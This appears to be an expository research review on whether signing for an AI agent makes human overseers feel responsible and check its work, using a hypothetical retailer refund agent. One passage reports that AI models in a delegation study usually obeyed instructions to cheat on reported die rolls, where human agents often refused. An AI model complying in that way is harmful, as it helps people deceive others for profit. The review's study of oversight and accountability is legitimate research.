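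The sample of thirteen people is small, but each person tried every level, which makes the comparison more sensitive. The two measures agreed closely in this experiment, but they don't always. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents new psychology research shows* describes a later experiment in which people said they felt less in control and less responsible when they worked with a virtual partner than when they worked alone, although their time estimates suggested the opposite. Studies of how responsible people feel should therefore ask them directly as well as collect their time estimates.

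Automation does not always weaken people's sense of agency. Pagliari and colleagues found mixed results in their review. In one game they described, players had to move a dot despite delayed controls. The players felt more in control when a program ignored only their wrong commands than when it carried out every command. Help that lets people do what they meant to do may strengthen their sense of agency. If an agent fetched the warehouse's records for Chloe, it would do more of the work, but she might feel more in control because she could finally tell good claims from bad ones.

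Working with AI can even make people take more responsibility. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine being on a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans. The scenario didn't make clear which member was at fault. In the first study, of 302 people, participants assigned themselves 47.8 points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI, and 40.8 when it was a human. In two later studies, the difference was about 10 points. The researchers attribute this to people seeing the AI as less autonomous than a human teammate.

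This is compatible with the drone experiment because the comparisons differ. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human partner with an AI, while Faas and colleagues kept the AI and removed people's choices. Ben might feel more responsible for a bad refund by the agent than for one by Chloe, and still feel less responsible than if he had paid it himself. But people in the loan studies imagined a mistake, and may not know how they would feel about a real one. The researchers also did not preregister the studies (publish their plans beforehand).

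Neither set of results predicts how signing would affect people's sense of responsibility. Berberian and colleagues measured whether people felt they had caused a particular manoeuvre a few seconds earlier. Ben doesn't cause individual refunds in that way, and his responsibility comes from his role. He could feel that he didn't cause the $900 payment and still feel strongly that he was responsible for getting the process right.

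### Honesty when people delegate

Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted on their own. If the same happens when people instruct an AI agent, they might let it do things they would be ashamed to do themselves.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their first study, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen. For each roll, they earned the number they reported in cents, so they could earn more by lying. Some people reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

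| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | About 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out. Telling the program to report a two as a six is plainly dishonest, but turning a dial towards profit leaves the details to the program.

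The 15% figure is less dramatic than it looks, because the researchers counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch from "maximize accuracy" as at least partly dishonest. But the main findings held when they analysed the reported numbers instead. Honesty fell even when people wrote exact rules, which the researchers had not expected, so a clear instruction reduces the problem but does not remove it.

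In a third study, Köbis and colleagues had people instruct agents in ordinary language, as deployers usually do. The 390 participants classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for an AI and for a human. In a similar study with a tax on earnings, people intended AI agents to declare slightly less of their income than human agents (82.9% versus 85.0%). The vagueness of the instructions therefore seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. But human agents often refused to cheat, while the AI models tested, since replaced by newer ones, usually did as they were told.

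This gives deployers a reason to prefer detailed acknowledgments. If the retailer told the agent only to "keep refund costs down", Ben could benefit when the agent refused valid claims, without having asked for that. He would find it harder to sign a sentence saying "I accept that the agent will refuse some customers who are owed money", and having to write it might lead him to change the instruction.

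Still, Köbis and colleagues measured honesty rather than felt responsibility. People may have turned the dial because they felt less responsible for what the program did, or because a setting labelled "maximize profit" made cheating look like an accepted part of the game. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions, but could not clearly interpret the answers. Researchers could use the same method for a simple first test of signing, by asking half of the people with the dial to sign for the program's reports before it ran and checking whether fewer of them cheated.

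### The experiment that would settle it

A dice game lasts minutes, so a full test would need people who oversee a working agent for several weeks. Researchers could recruit people who are about to take charge of an agent like the retailer's, one from each team, and randomly assign them to three groups:

- **No step:** a manager tells them that they are responsible for the agent, and they sign nothing.
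- **Tick-box:** they also tick "I accept responsibility for this agent".
- **Specific statement:** they also write and sign what they have checked, which risks they accept and what they will watch.

All participants should read the same test report and have the same power to pause the agent. Otherwise, people who signed the specific statement might do better because they knew more, which is the same flaw as in Liu and Wu's comparison. Participants must also be free to refuse to sign. The researchers should analyze those who refuse as part of their assigned group, because dropping them would leave only the most willing signers and make signing look more effective than it is.

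The researchers would measure how responsible people feel straight after launch and again six weeks later. They should ask before anyone knows of a mistake, because after a loss people may answer a question about responsibility as if it were about blame. A suitable question would be "How far is it up to you to make sure that this agent pays only valid refunds?" Answering the first questionnaire could remind people of their duties, so half of each group could skip it.

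The researchers could measure checking by planting false claims in the agent's work over the six weeks, blocking the payments so that nobody lost money, and counting how many of the claims the overseer caught. Participants would agree at the start that some cases might be tests, without knowing which. To detect diffusion of responsibility, the researchers would also need to question one colleague in each team who had not signed, and plant errors in that person's work too.

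The three predictions would then lead to different results, compared with teams in which nobody signed.

| Prediction | The signer at launch | The signer six weeks later | The colleague who did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing creates commitment | Feels more responsible, especially after the specific statement | Still feels more responsible and catches more errors | No particular change |
| People treat signing as routine | Feels no different, at least after ticking a box | Feels no different and catches no more errors | No change |
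| Signing relieves colleagues | May feel more responsible | May catch more errors | Feels less responsible and catches fewer errors |

The experiment would need many more people than Liu and Wu had. Suppose that signing raises felt responsibility by 0.3 standard deviations, which is slightly less than half a point on a seven-point scale if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction (a 5% two-sided test).

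With n people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. The 5% test requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. For the observed difference to pass that mark 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. That gives:

0.3 = 2.80 × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.80² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 174.2

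So each group needs about 175 people, or about 525 across three groups. As a check, the same formula gives 128 per group for a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, close to the 130 that Nyilasy and colleagues calculated. With 24 people per group, as in Liu and Wu's experiment, the difference would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.

Comparing every pair of groups requires three tests, each with its own chance of a false positive. A standard correction for this raises the required sample to about 233 people per group, or roughly 700 in total. If a fifth of them changed jobs or stopped responding before the second questionnaire, the researchers would need to start with about 875.

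A large software supplier could use its customers to reach 875 people who oversee agents, which is more than any retailer has. Microsoft's Entra, for example, already makes people sponsors without asking them to accept the role. With its customers' consent, Microsoft could show some new sponsors a tick-box, ask others for a specific statement, leave the rest as they are now, and send all of them the same questions six weeks later. Planting errors would take more work because each customer would have to help create false cases and block the payments.

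## Whether assigned responsibility improves later checking

Even if signing made Ben feel more responsible for the refund agent, the retailer would benefit only if he or Chloe then caught more of the agent's mistakes. Experiments on hiring, flying and programming suggest that feeling responsible often doesn't lead people to catch more mistakes, because even those who check more can fail to look where the mistake is.

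### Telling recruiters that they are responsible

*Check the box!* reports the closest test, a hiring experiment. The researchers recruited 100 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters, and analysed the results of 93. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants. A dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings. In each set, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title.

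The dashboard's front page showed the ratings and a few keywords. People had to open individual applicants' pages to discover the errors. They could also read transcripts in which each applicant answered a chatbot's questions about their personality.

Before starting, everyone read one of three printed introductions. The control group's version only explained how to use the dashboard. The other two included the same explanation and added something to it:

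- **Responsibility:** This version cited the EU's rule against decisions based solely on automated processing. It told people "you are obligated to verify the dashboard's assessment" and "You are responsible for the selection decision." It also announced that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.
- **Possible errors:** This version explained how the software had produced the ratings and warned that similar systems had made errors. It called it "essential to verify the dashboard's assessment by checking all relevant information".

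The researchers also varied the front page, showing half of the people one percentage score for each applicant and the other half separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The three introductions and two displays made six groups. The table combines the two displays because the effect of the introductions did not depend on which display people saw.

| Average result | Control | Responsibility | Possible errors |
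|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed applicant pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Seconds spent on transcripts, second job | 15 | 18 | 32 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |
| People's rating of their own decisions, out of five | 3.72 | 4.16 | 4.26 |

People who read that they were responsible did not check significantly more than the control group, while people who read about possible errors checked more on some measures. Neither group chose significantly better applicants than the control group. The task was probably too easy to reveal much improvement, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five.

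In the second job, the clear increase in checking was in the use of the transcripts, which could not reveal the planted errors. Across all groups, people who spent more time on the applicants' pages tended to choose better. The warning still left people more satisfied with their decisions than the control group was, so a deployer that relied on those satisfaction ratings would have thought the warning had improved people's choices.

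These results don't rule out a benefit from assigning responsibility. In the first job, the 95% confidence interval for the responsibility group runs from about four fewer detailed pages than the control group to eight more, which includes the gain of nearly seven pages among people who read about errors. The experiment therefore can't show that the warning works better than the statement of responsibility. Both versions also included an instruction to verify the ratings, so any difference between their effects must come from the reasons given or from the explanation of how the software worked.

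It is also unclear how much the statement changed people's sense of responsibility. The responsibility group scored 3.5 out of 5, against 2.6 in the control group. But the scores came from a question about whether people had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law. That question combined a feeling, a claim about behaviour and a law that the control group's introduction did not mention. Despite the responsibility group's higher score, the dashboard's logs showed no clear increase in checking.

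### Students and pilots in flight simulators

Research on flight automation gives a more hopeful answer. It distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated system did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Chloe would make a commission error if she approved the television refund while her screen showed that the television had not been returned.

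In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from automation bias than students who were not. This is the main experimental support for the idea that accountability reduces automation bias.

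*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students, who identified friends and enemies in a simulated battle. Their automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Accountability seems to have prevented the extra errors that came with the less reliable aid.

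Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But a later analysis of the same pilots found that those who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other information and less likely to make errors.

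This comparison does not show that feeling accountable made pilots check more, because the researchers could randomly assign the demand for accountability but not the feeling. Pilots who were more careful or more experienced may have both felt accountable and checked more. Checking could also have produced the feeling, because a pilot who had just verified every instruction could honestly describe themselves as accountable. The researchers also made the comparison after seeing how the pilots had performed, when it is easier to find a pattern that arose by chance.

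*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports paired experiments with students and pilots that found the same association between feeling accountable and checking. It probably draws on the same research programme, so it adds little independent support. Even a strong association in many samples would not establish which one causes the other.

Imposed accountability may have failed with the pilots because they already felt answerable for their flying. Unlike students in a laboratory, pilots work under professional rules. If this explanation is right, an acknowledgment step would have the most effect on people who have never thought of an agent as their job, such as the employees whom Entra makes sponsors by default.

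The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An investigator who asked Chloe whether she had seen proof of the television's return could therefore get a sincere but false answer. That is another reason to record what her screen displayed.

### A second person, a prompt or better training

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested several other ways to improve checking. Students kept a simulated aircraft on target while monitoring gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when something needed a response, but it was sometimes wrong. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

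The first experiment compared 40 students who had the aid with 40 who did not. The aid failed to report six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six false instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although the correct information was on the same screen. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (88.7 versus 83.7).

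Students who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. This is consistent with diffusion of responsibility between people and machines. However, the students answered the question after the session, so those who had relied heavily on the aid may just have been describing what they had done.

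In the second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Skitka also varied the students' training and whether the word "Verify" appeared with each of the aid's instructions. Pairs made about as many errors as individuals, and the prompt made no difference.

Training had a limited effect. One group of students learned that they *could* check the aid's instructions, a second that they *must*, and a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six possible commission errors, the groups made 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 on average. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Its members still followed more than two-fifths of the false instructions, and the training did not reduce omission errors.

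The results for the "must verify" group are especially relevant to acknowledgment forms, because many forms do little more than order people to check. Giving that order helped less than explaining how checking goes wrong. It makes sense that omission errors did not fall, because an event that the aid doesn't report gives people no cue to look, whereas a false instruction gives them something to question. Most of the retailer's refunds are like unreported events, since the agent pays them without asking anyone.

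Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, asked whether accountability still works when nobody in authority is watching, as is usual at work. Forty people played a game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in the player's and partner's individual scores, but not significantly in the combined score. People who expected an interview did not rate themselves as significantly better prepared to justify their decisions.

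The experiment suggests that expecting an interview can change people's behaviour without a supervisor in the room. But people who think nobody is collecting data may stop trying, so carelessness in one group, rather than accountability in the other, may explain part of the difference between them. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long such effects last, which matters a great deal for an approval that runs for four months.

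### Active checking that misses the defect

The flight experiments involved fairly simple automation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising an AI agent that wrote code. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described accepting its work with little thought. Some did so on purpose when a task seemed unimportant. Others noticed they were doing it only when something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

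The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills two rounds of three short tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. The program with the silent defect passed a set of automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The program with the visible failure did not pass, and a comment explained the problem. People could read and change the code, run their own tests or question the agent. They could finish a task only once the program passed the automatic checks, but they were told in the instructions that passing did not guarantee a correct program.

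Dissanayake and colleagues report that people readily noticed the visible failures, but they do not give a percentage. A percentage would mean little, because nobody could hand in a program that was still failing. The correct programs contained nothing to detect. The useful detection rates therefore come from the silent defects, and the table shows how many of these defects people found and fixed.

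| Silent defects | Fixed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28 of 71 | 39% |
| First round | 10 of 36 | 28% |
| Second round | 18 of 35 | 51% |
| Task with the lowest rate | 1 of 12 | 8% |
| Task with the highest rate | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Immediately after a visible failure | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| After a visible failure and then a correct program | 1 of 11 | 9% |

People were usually confident even when they missed a silent defect. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

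In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond the automatic checks. In 23 cases they did only something general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. People failed to recognise what the evidence meant in five of those 35 cases, recognised the defect but did not fix it in four, and fixed it in the other 26. They fixed two more defects by other means.

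One task shows why general checking failed. The agent had to add up each customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A person would think of that test only by asking how this particular program might be wrong.

The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. A deployer choosing someone to check an agent's work should therefore give more weight to knowledge of the work than to experience with agents.

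The improvement in the second round is encouraging. By then, people had seen the results of their first three programs, and many had learned that they had approved a faulty one. They were no more likely than before to do extra checks, but their checks were better at exposing the defect, and they were better at recognising it. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because there was no comparison group that went without the results.

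A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. They fixed half of the silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only a hint that a single success can make people relax again.

Clicks and keystrokes did not give deployers a simple sign of whether someone was checking properly. When people fixed a silent defect, they had spent about 62% of the time not typing, perhaps reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. They also took nearly twice as long when they fixed the defect, although some of that time went on repairing the program. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs either. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat useful, but only when compared with the same person's usual rating.

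Dissanayake and colleagues did not assign different levels of responsibility, so their experiment can't show whether doing so would have helped. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have put more effort into a serious one. Such people might check more if they were responsible for the result. But many participants had already checked and felt sure, and more effort of the same kind would have achieved little for them. A person who signs "I have checked this agent" may be sincere and still have missed the fault. A statement of what they tested would let someone else notice what was not tested.

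### Answering for the method or for the result

People can be required to justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) or to answer for whether it turned out well (outcome accountability). Chloe's manager could apply the first by asking what evidence she looked at before approving a refund, and the second by counting how many of her approvals turned out to be wrong.

Most laboratory research has favoured process accountability, in which people answer for how they decide, over accountability for results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) summarises earlier experiments in which people who answered for results became more attached to failing decisions, thought in less complex ways or paid less attention. One explanation is that pressure for results makes people anxious but gives them no guidance on how to do better.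 Someone who has to explain their method has a reason to examine the evidence.

But those experiments mostly lasted a single session, and the researchers knew both the right answer and a good way of reaching it. To study a longer period in which nobody knew the best method, Chang and colleagues recruited 1,850 people for a ten-month forecasting tournament with up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They gave everyone the same training and, by random assignment, held them accountable for their accuracy, their method or both equally.

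The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probability of each possible outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

When Chang and colleagues averaged each group's forecasts, people accountable for accuracy (outcome accountability) scored 0.277, those accountable for their method (process accountability) scored 0.330, and those accountable for both scored 0.297, where lower is better. The advantage of outcome over process accountability was modest, at 0.23 standard deviations, but unlikely to be due to chance. However, forecasters accountable for their method wrote explanations that did more to help other people improve their forecasts.

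A separate comparison suggested that any accountability for accuracy was much better than none. The scores were 0.282 with accountability and 0.411 without it, where lower is better. That evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the group without accountability, and that group received no training or feedback. Training alone made little difference elsewhere in the tournament, but feedback could have.

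Half of the process score, which the researchers used to judge people's methods, came from other forecasters' ratings of written explanations. The other half came from activity measures, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many news links they clicked. These measures had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, but people can click a link without learning anything from it. The coding experiment gives a similar reason for caution. If Chloe had to open five screens before approving a refund, she could open all five every time without noticing that the television was missing.

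Outcome accountability requires that people find out how their decisions turned out, so it suits frequent decisions whose errors come to light quickly. The forecasters got an accuracy score about three times a month. Chloe may never learn that a refund was false unless someone compares her approvals with the warehouse's records. Process accountability is better suited to rare and serious harms, because waiting for outcomes would be reckless and one bad result would be weak evidence of whether the person had been careful.

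In Ben's detailed acknowledgment, the promise to check 40 refunds every Monday concerns his method, and the limit of $6,000 a month concerns results. The limit only works if the retailer looks for losses, because a false refund that nobody discovers does not count towards it. The promise would be stronger if it said what he must compare each refund with.

The effect of accountability may also depend on whom people expect to answer to. A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which Wilkins describes, found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience. If people know what their manager wants to hear, they can prepare to justify that instead of examining the evidence. Ben would have more reason to be critical if an auditor outside his department might question him than if he answered only to a manager who wanted the agent launched.

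### What research on signatures adds

A well-known paper, *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012), once seemed to show that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top rather than at the bottom. The proposed explanation was that signing first made people think about honesty before they had a chance to lie. In one study, car insurance customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles, which could raise their premiums. Some government agencies adopted the idea.

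Later experiments did not replicate the finding. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), including all five of the original researchers, tested the same idea in five new experiments with 4,559 people, then repeated one of the original experiments with 1,235. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, they reported no effect of signing first.

In 2021, the behavioural scientists Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published evidence on their blog, Data Colada, that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September. In 2023, the three also reported evidence of tampering in the data from one of the paper's laboratory experiments.

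The 2012 paper therefore doesn't support making people sign before an agent goes live. The other reasons for signing before launch still stand, since they don't depend on a signature making people more honest. The failed replications don't show that signatures never matter, because they mainly tested whether it matters where on a form people sign. Even the original claim was about honesty over facts people already knew, whereas Chloe doesn't know whether the television came back.

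Financial auditing offers evidence from real work. In many countries, the audit partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit, used to sign the report only in the firm's name. The UK began requiring partners to sign in their own names for financial years that began on or after 6 April 2008. Supporters expected partners to take more care if the public could see who was responsible.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British audits before and after the signature requirement. Auditors became more likely to express reservations about a company's accounts, and companies reported fewer unusual accounting adjustments, which managers can use to make profits look better. Both changes are indirect signs of stricter auditing. Audit fees also rose, possibly because partners did more work or charged for the extra risk.

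However, the requirement took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious, and researchers can't fully separate the two. Results from other countries are less favourable. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, found no evidence of better audits after the Netherlands introduced a similar rule. The United States chose to have audit firms disclose the partner's name instead of requiring a personal signature. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) found little sign of an immediate improvement there, as they reported in *What's in a Name?*

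Audit partners are also in a different position from Ben. A partner signs after leading months of work by trained staff under professional standards, and a regulator may inspect the files. The signature makes the partner's existing responsibility public. Ben's form would stay inside the retailer, and much of what he signs for is work he has yet to do. Since a public signature has uncertain effects even on people whose job is checking, a private one is unlikely to be a dependable way to make Ben check more.

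### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in what people had to answer for and in how hard the errors were to find. The table compares the experiments that directly varied accountability or responsibility.

| Experiment | What people answered for | How they could find an error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students | Overall performance or accurate decisions | Look at gauges or a map on the same screen | Fewer errors |
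| Mosier and colleagues, pilots | Their performance and use of the automation | Compare the automation with other cockpit information | No significant effect |
| *Check the box!*, mostly students | The selection decision and their reasoning | Open the right page and compare it with the job description | No significant effect |
| Liu and Wu, physicians | The diagnosis, alone | Use medical knowledge to judge the AI's reasoning | No clear effect |
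| Chang and colleagues, forecasters | Accuracy, method or both | Study the news and learn from earlier results | Accuracy was best |

The difficulty of finding the error is probably the most important difference. Accountability gives people a reason to make an effort, and in the student flight simulator effort was almost all they needed, because a glance at a reliable gauge would show whether there was an error. The physicians had no such gauge, and the recruiters had to find the right page and know what to compare. The coding experiment did not vary accountability, but people in it had the same difficulty, since they made an effort and still ran the wrong test. If the retailer put the warehouse's record next to each claim, Chloe's task would be more like reading a gauge, and holding her accountable would be more likely to help.

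Another likely reason is what people were held responsible for. People accountable for "accurate decisions" know what counts as success, while those told "You are responsible for the selection decision" don't learn what they might be getting wrong. The hiring researchers suggest that responsibility improves performance when it concerns the process and not the outcome. Their own experiment casts doubt on that explanation, because they had told the responsibility group to expect questions about its reasoning. So does the flight experiment, in which accountability for accuracy helped. More likely, a general statement gave people no clue about where to look.

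The comparison groups may also have felt responsible already. The hiring researchers note that people in laboratories expect someone to evaluate them, which makes it hard to create a group that feels no responsibility. Physicians, like the pilots, bring a sense of duty from their jobs. In either case, a new statement of responsibility would add little.

Some experiments could also have missed a real effect. Liu and Wu's groups were small, and nearly everyone in the hiring experiment chose well. Expecting to answer for their decisions might help people more in a harder task, or less if they are too busy to act on their intentions.

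Finally, most of the experiments ended within a few hours, so they measured people who had just learned that they were accountable. The forecasters stayed accountable for ten months, but they also got regular feedback on their performance. Ben's approval lasts four months. If nobody compares paid refunds with the warehouse's records, he could do his Monday checks faithfully until the end of December without learning that they were missing the false claims.

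## When the responsible person has little control over the agent

Ben could at least change what he compares the refunds with each Monday, but Chloe has less influence over her own job. She did not choose the agent, the $200 limit or what the approval request shows, yet her name is on the approval of the $900 refund. She could take the blame for a loss she had little chance of preventing.

### Moral crumple zones

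*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failed system takes the blame despite having had limited control over it, and the technology keeps its good reputation. Elish says this can happen by accident or on purpose.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument directly displayed the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from a reading on another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup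 pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures, but also found systemic problems at the plant. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to explaining it by their actions alone. The plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters and saved money on testing valves, and the control room's designers had left out the reading the operators most needed. Chloe's approval screen has a similar fault, because it leaves out the warehouse's record of returns.

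Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. By the time they reported the overdoses, months of investigation had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. Chloe is more exposed to blame than they were, because she took a visible action and the retailer's log immediately connects her with the refund.

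These cases illustrate the idea but can't show how often the pattern occurs, because Elish chose well-known accidents that fit it. Elish's argument also concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

Survey experiments give this some support. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people who read about a crash mainly blamed the driver, rather than the car or its manufacturer, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid it. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people held the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. Calling Chloe the agent's supervisor might therefore increase the blame she gets, even if it gives her no more control.

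But people don't always favour the machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people, using scenarios from driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether it was a human or a machine. This helps Chloe only if she can follow the rules of her job. Her workload rules out a thorough investigation of every refund, so if her job description requires one, she breaks a rule every time she approves a refund.

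### Explaining decisions that an AI made

Some workers have to answer for decisions they cannot change. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States about AI systems they used at work. Six were doctors, five worked in banking or lending, and five did jobs in which software scheduled shifts, allocated work or recommended decisions. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, took place at the person's workplace, and included a demonstration of the system.

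The doctors could overrule their systems and still made the final decision, but the finance workers could not overrule the automated underwriting software that approved or refused each loan. They still had to tell the customer the result. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. The officer could not explain why and could only apologise. Two branch managers described applicants who had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster. The software gave the managers little opportunity to add that information or change the result.

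Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide them has moved to an AI system. It can exist even when workers are formally free to disagree. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, choosing anything else "feels like the decision that needs defending". Chloe could be in the same position if her manager asks her to justify refusals but never approvals.

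The study has several limits. Each kind of AI role came almost entirely from one industry, so the finance workers' difficulties might come from banking rather than from the software's authority. The researchers did not interview customers, designers or the people who decided to deploy the systems. The interviews predate today's agents, since the researchers published the second half of the same sessions in 2024, and most of the systems were fairly conventional software for scheduling or supporting decisions. The finance workers mainly complained of having to explain a decision without knowing the reasons for it, which is a real burden but milder than the punishment or public blame in Elish's cases.

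Lee and colleagues suggest that before deployment an organisation should ask where the AI will sit in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its output, and what those people will need as a result. By asking these questions, the retailer would see that its register omits shop assistants. If the agent wrongly refuses a $150 refund, the customer may complain to a shop assistant who has never seen the agent and has no power to pay.

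### Measuring a person's influence

Chloe has more control than that assistant, since she can refuse a refund. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to calculate how much difference a person in such a position makes. They compare the final decisions with the automation's recommendations and measure how much of the variation in those decisions the recommendations don't explain.

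The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A decision that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a decision that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. If one of two outcomes has probability p, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The person's share of causal responsibility is then:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the final decision and Y is the automation's output. In the general version of the formula, Y covers everything the automation measured, inferred and chose. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the decision, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The share runs from 0, when Y completely determines the decision, to 1, when the decision is independent of Y.

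Suppose that the refund agent sends Chloe every large claim with a recommendation, and recommends approval half the time. She reverses 5% of its recommendations, equally in both directions. Half of the final decisions are still approvals, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once someone knows the recommendation, there is a 5% chance that the decision went the other way:

H(Z|Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.216 + 0.070 ≈ 0.29

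Her share is therefore about 0.29. This is much higher than 5% because it measures how unpredictable her decisions remain, not how many recommendations she reversed. The table gives the share for other rates of reversal.

| Recommendations Chloe reverses | Her share | How she might be working |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Accepting every recommendation |
| 1% | 0.08 | Stepping in very rarely |
| 5% | 0.29 | Stepping in about 20 times in 400 |
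| 50% | 1 | Ignoring the agent and tossing a coin |
| 100% | 0 | Always doing the opposite of what the agent recommends |

The last two rows suggest that a high share does not indicate good work, and that a low share does not always mean the person is passive.

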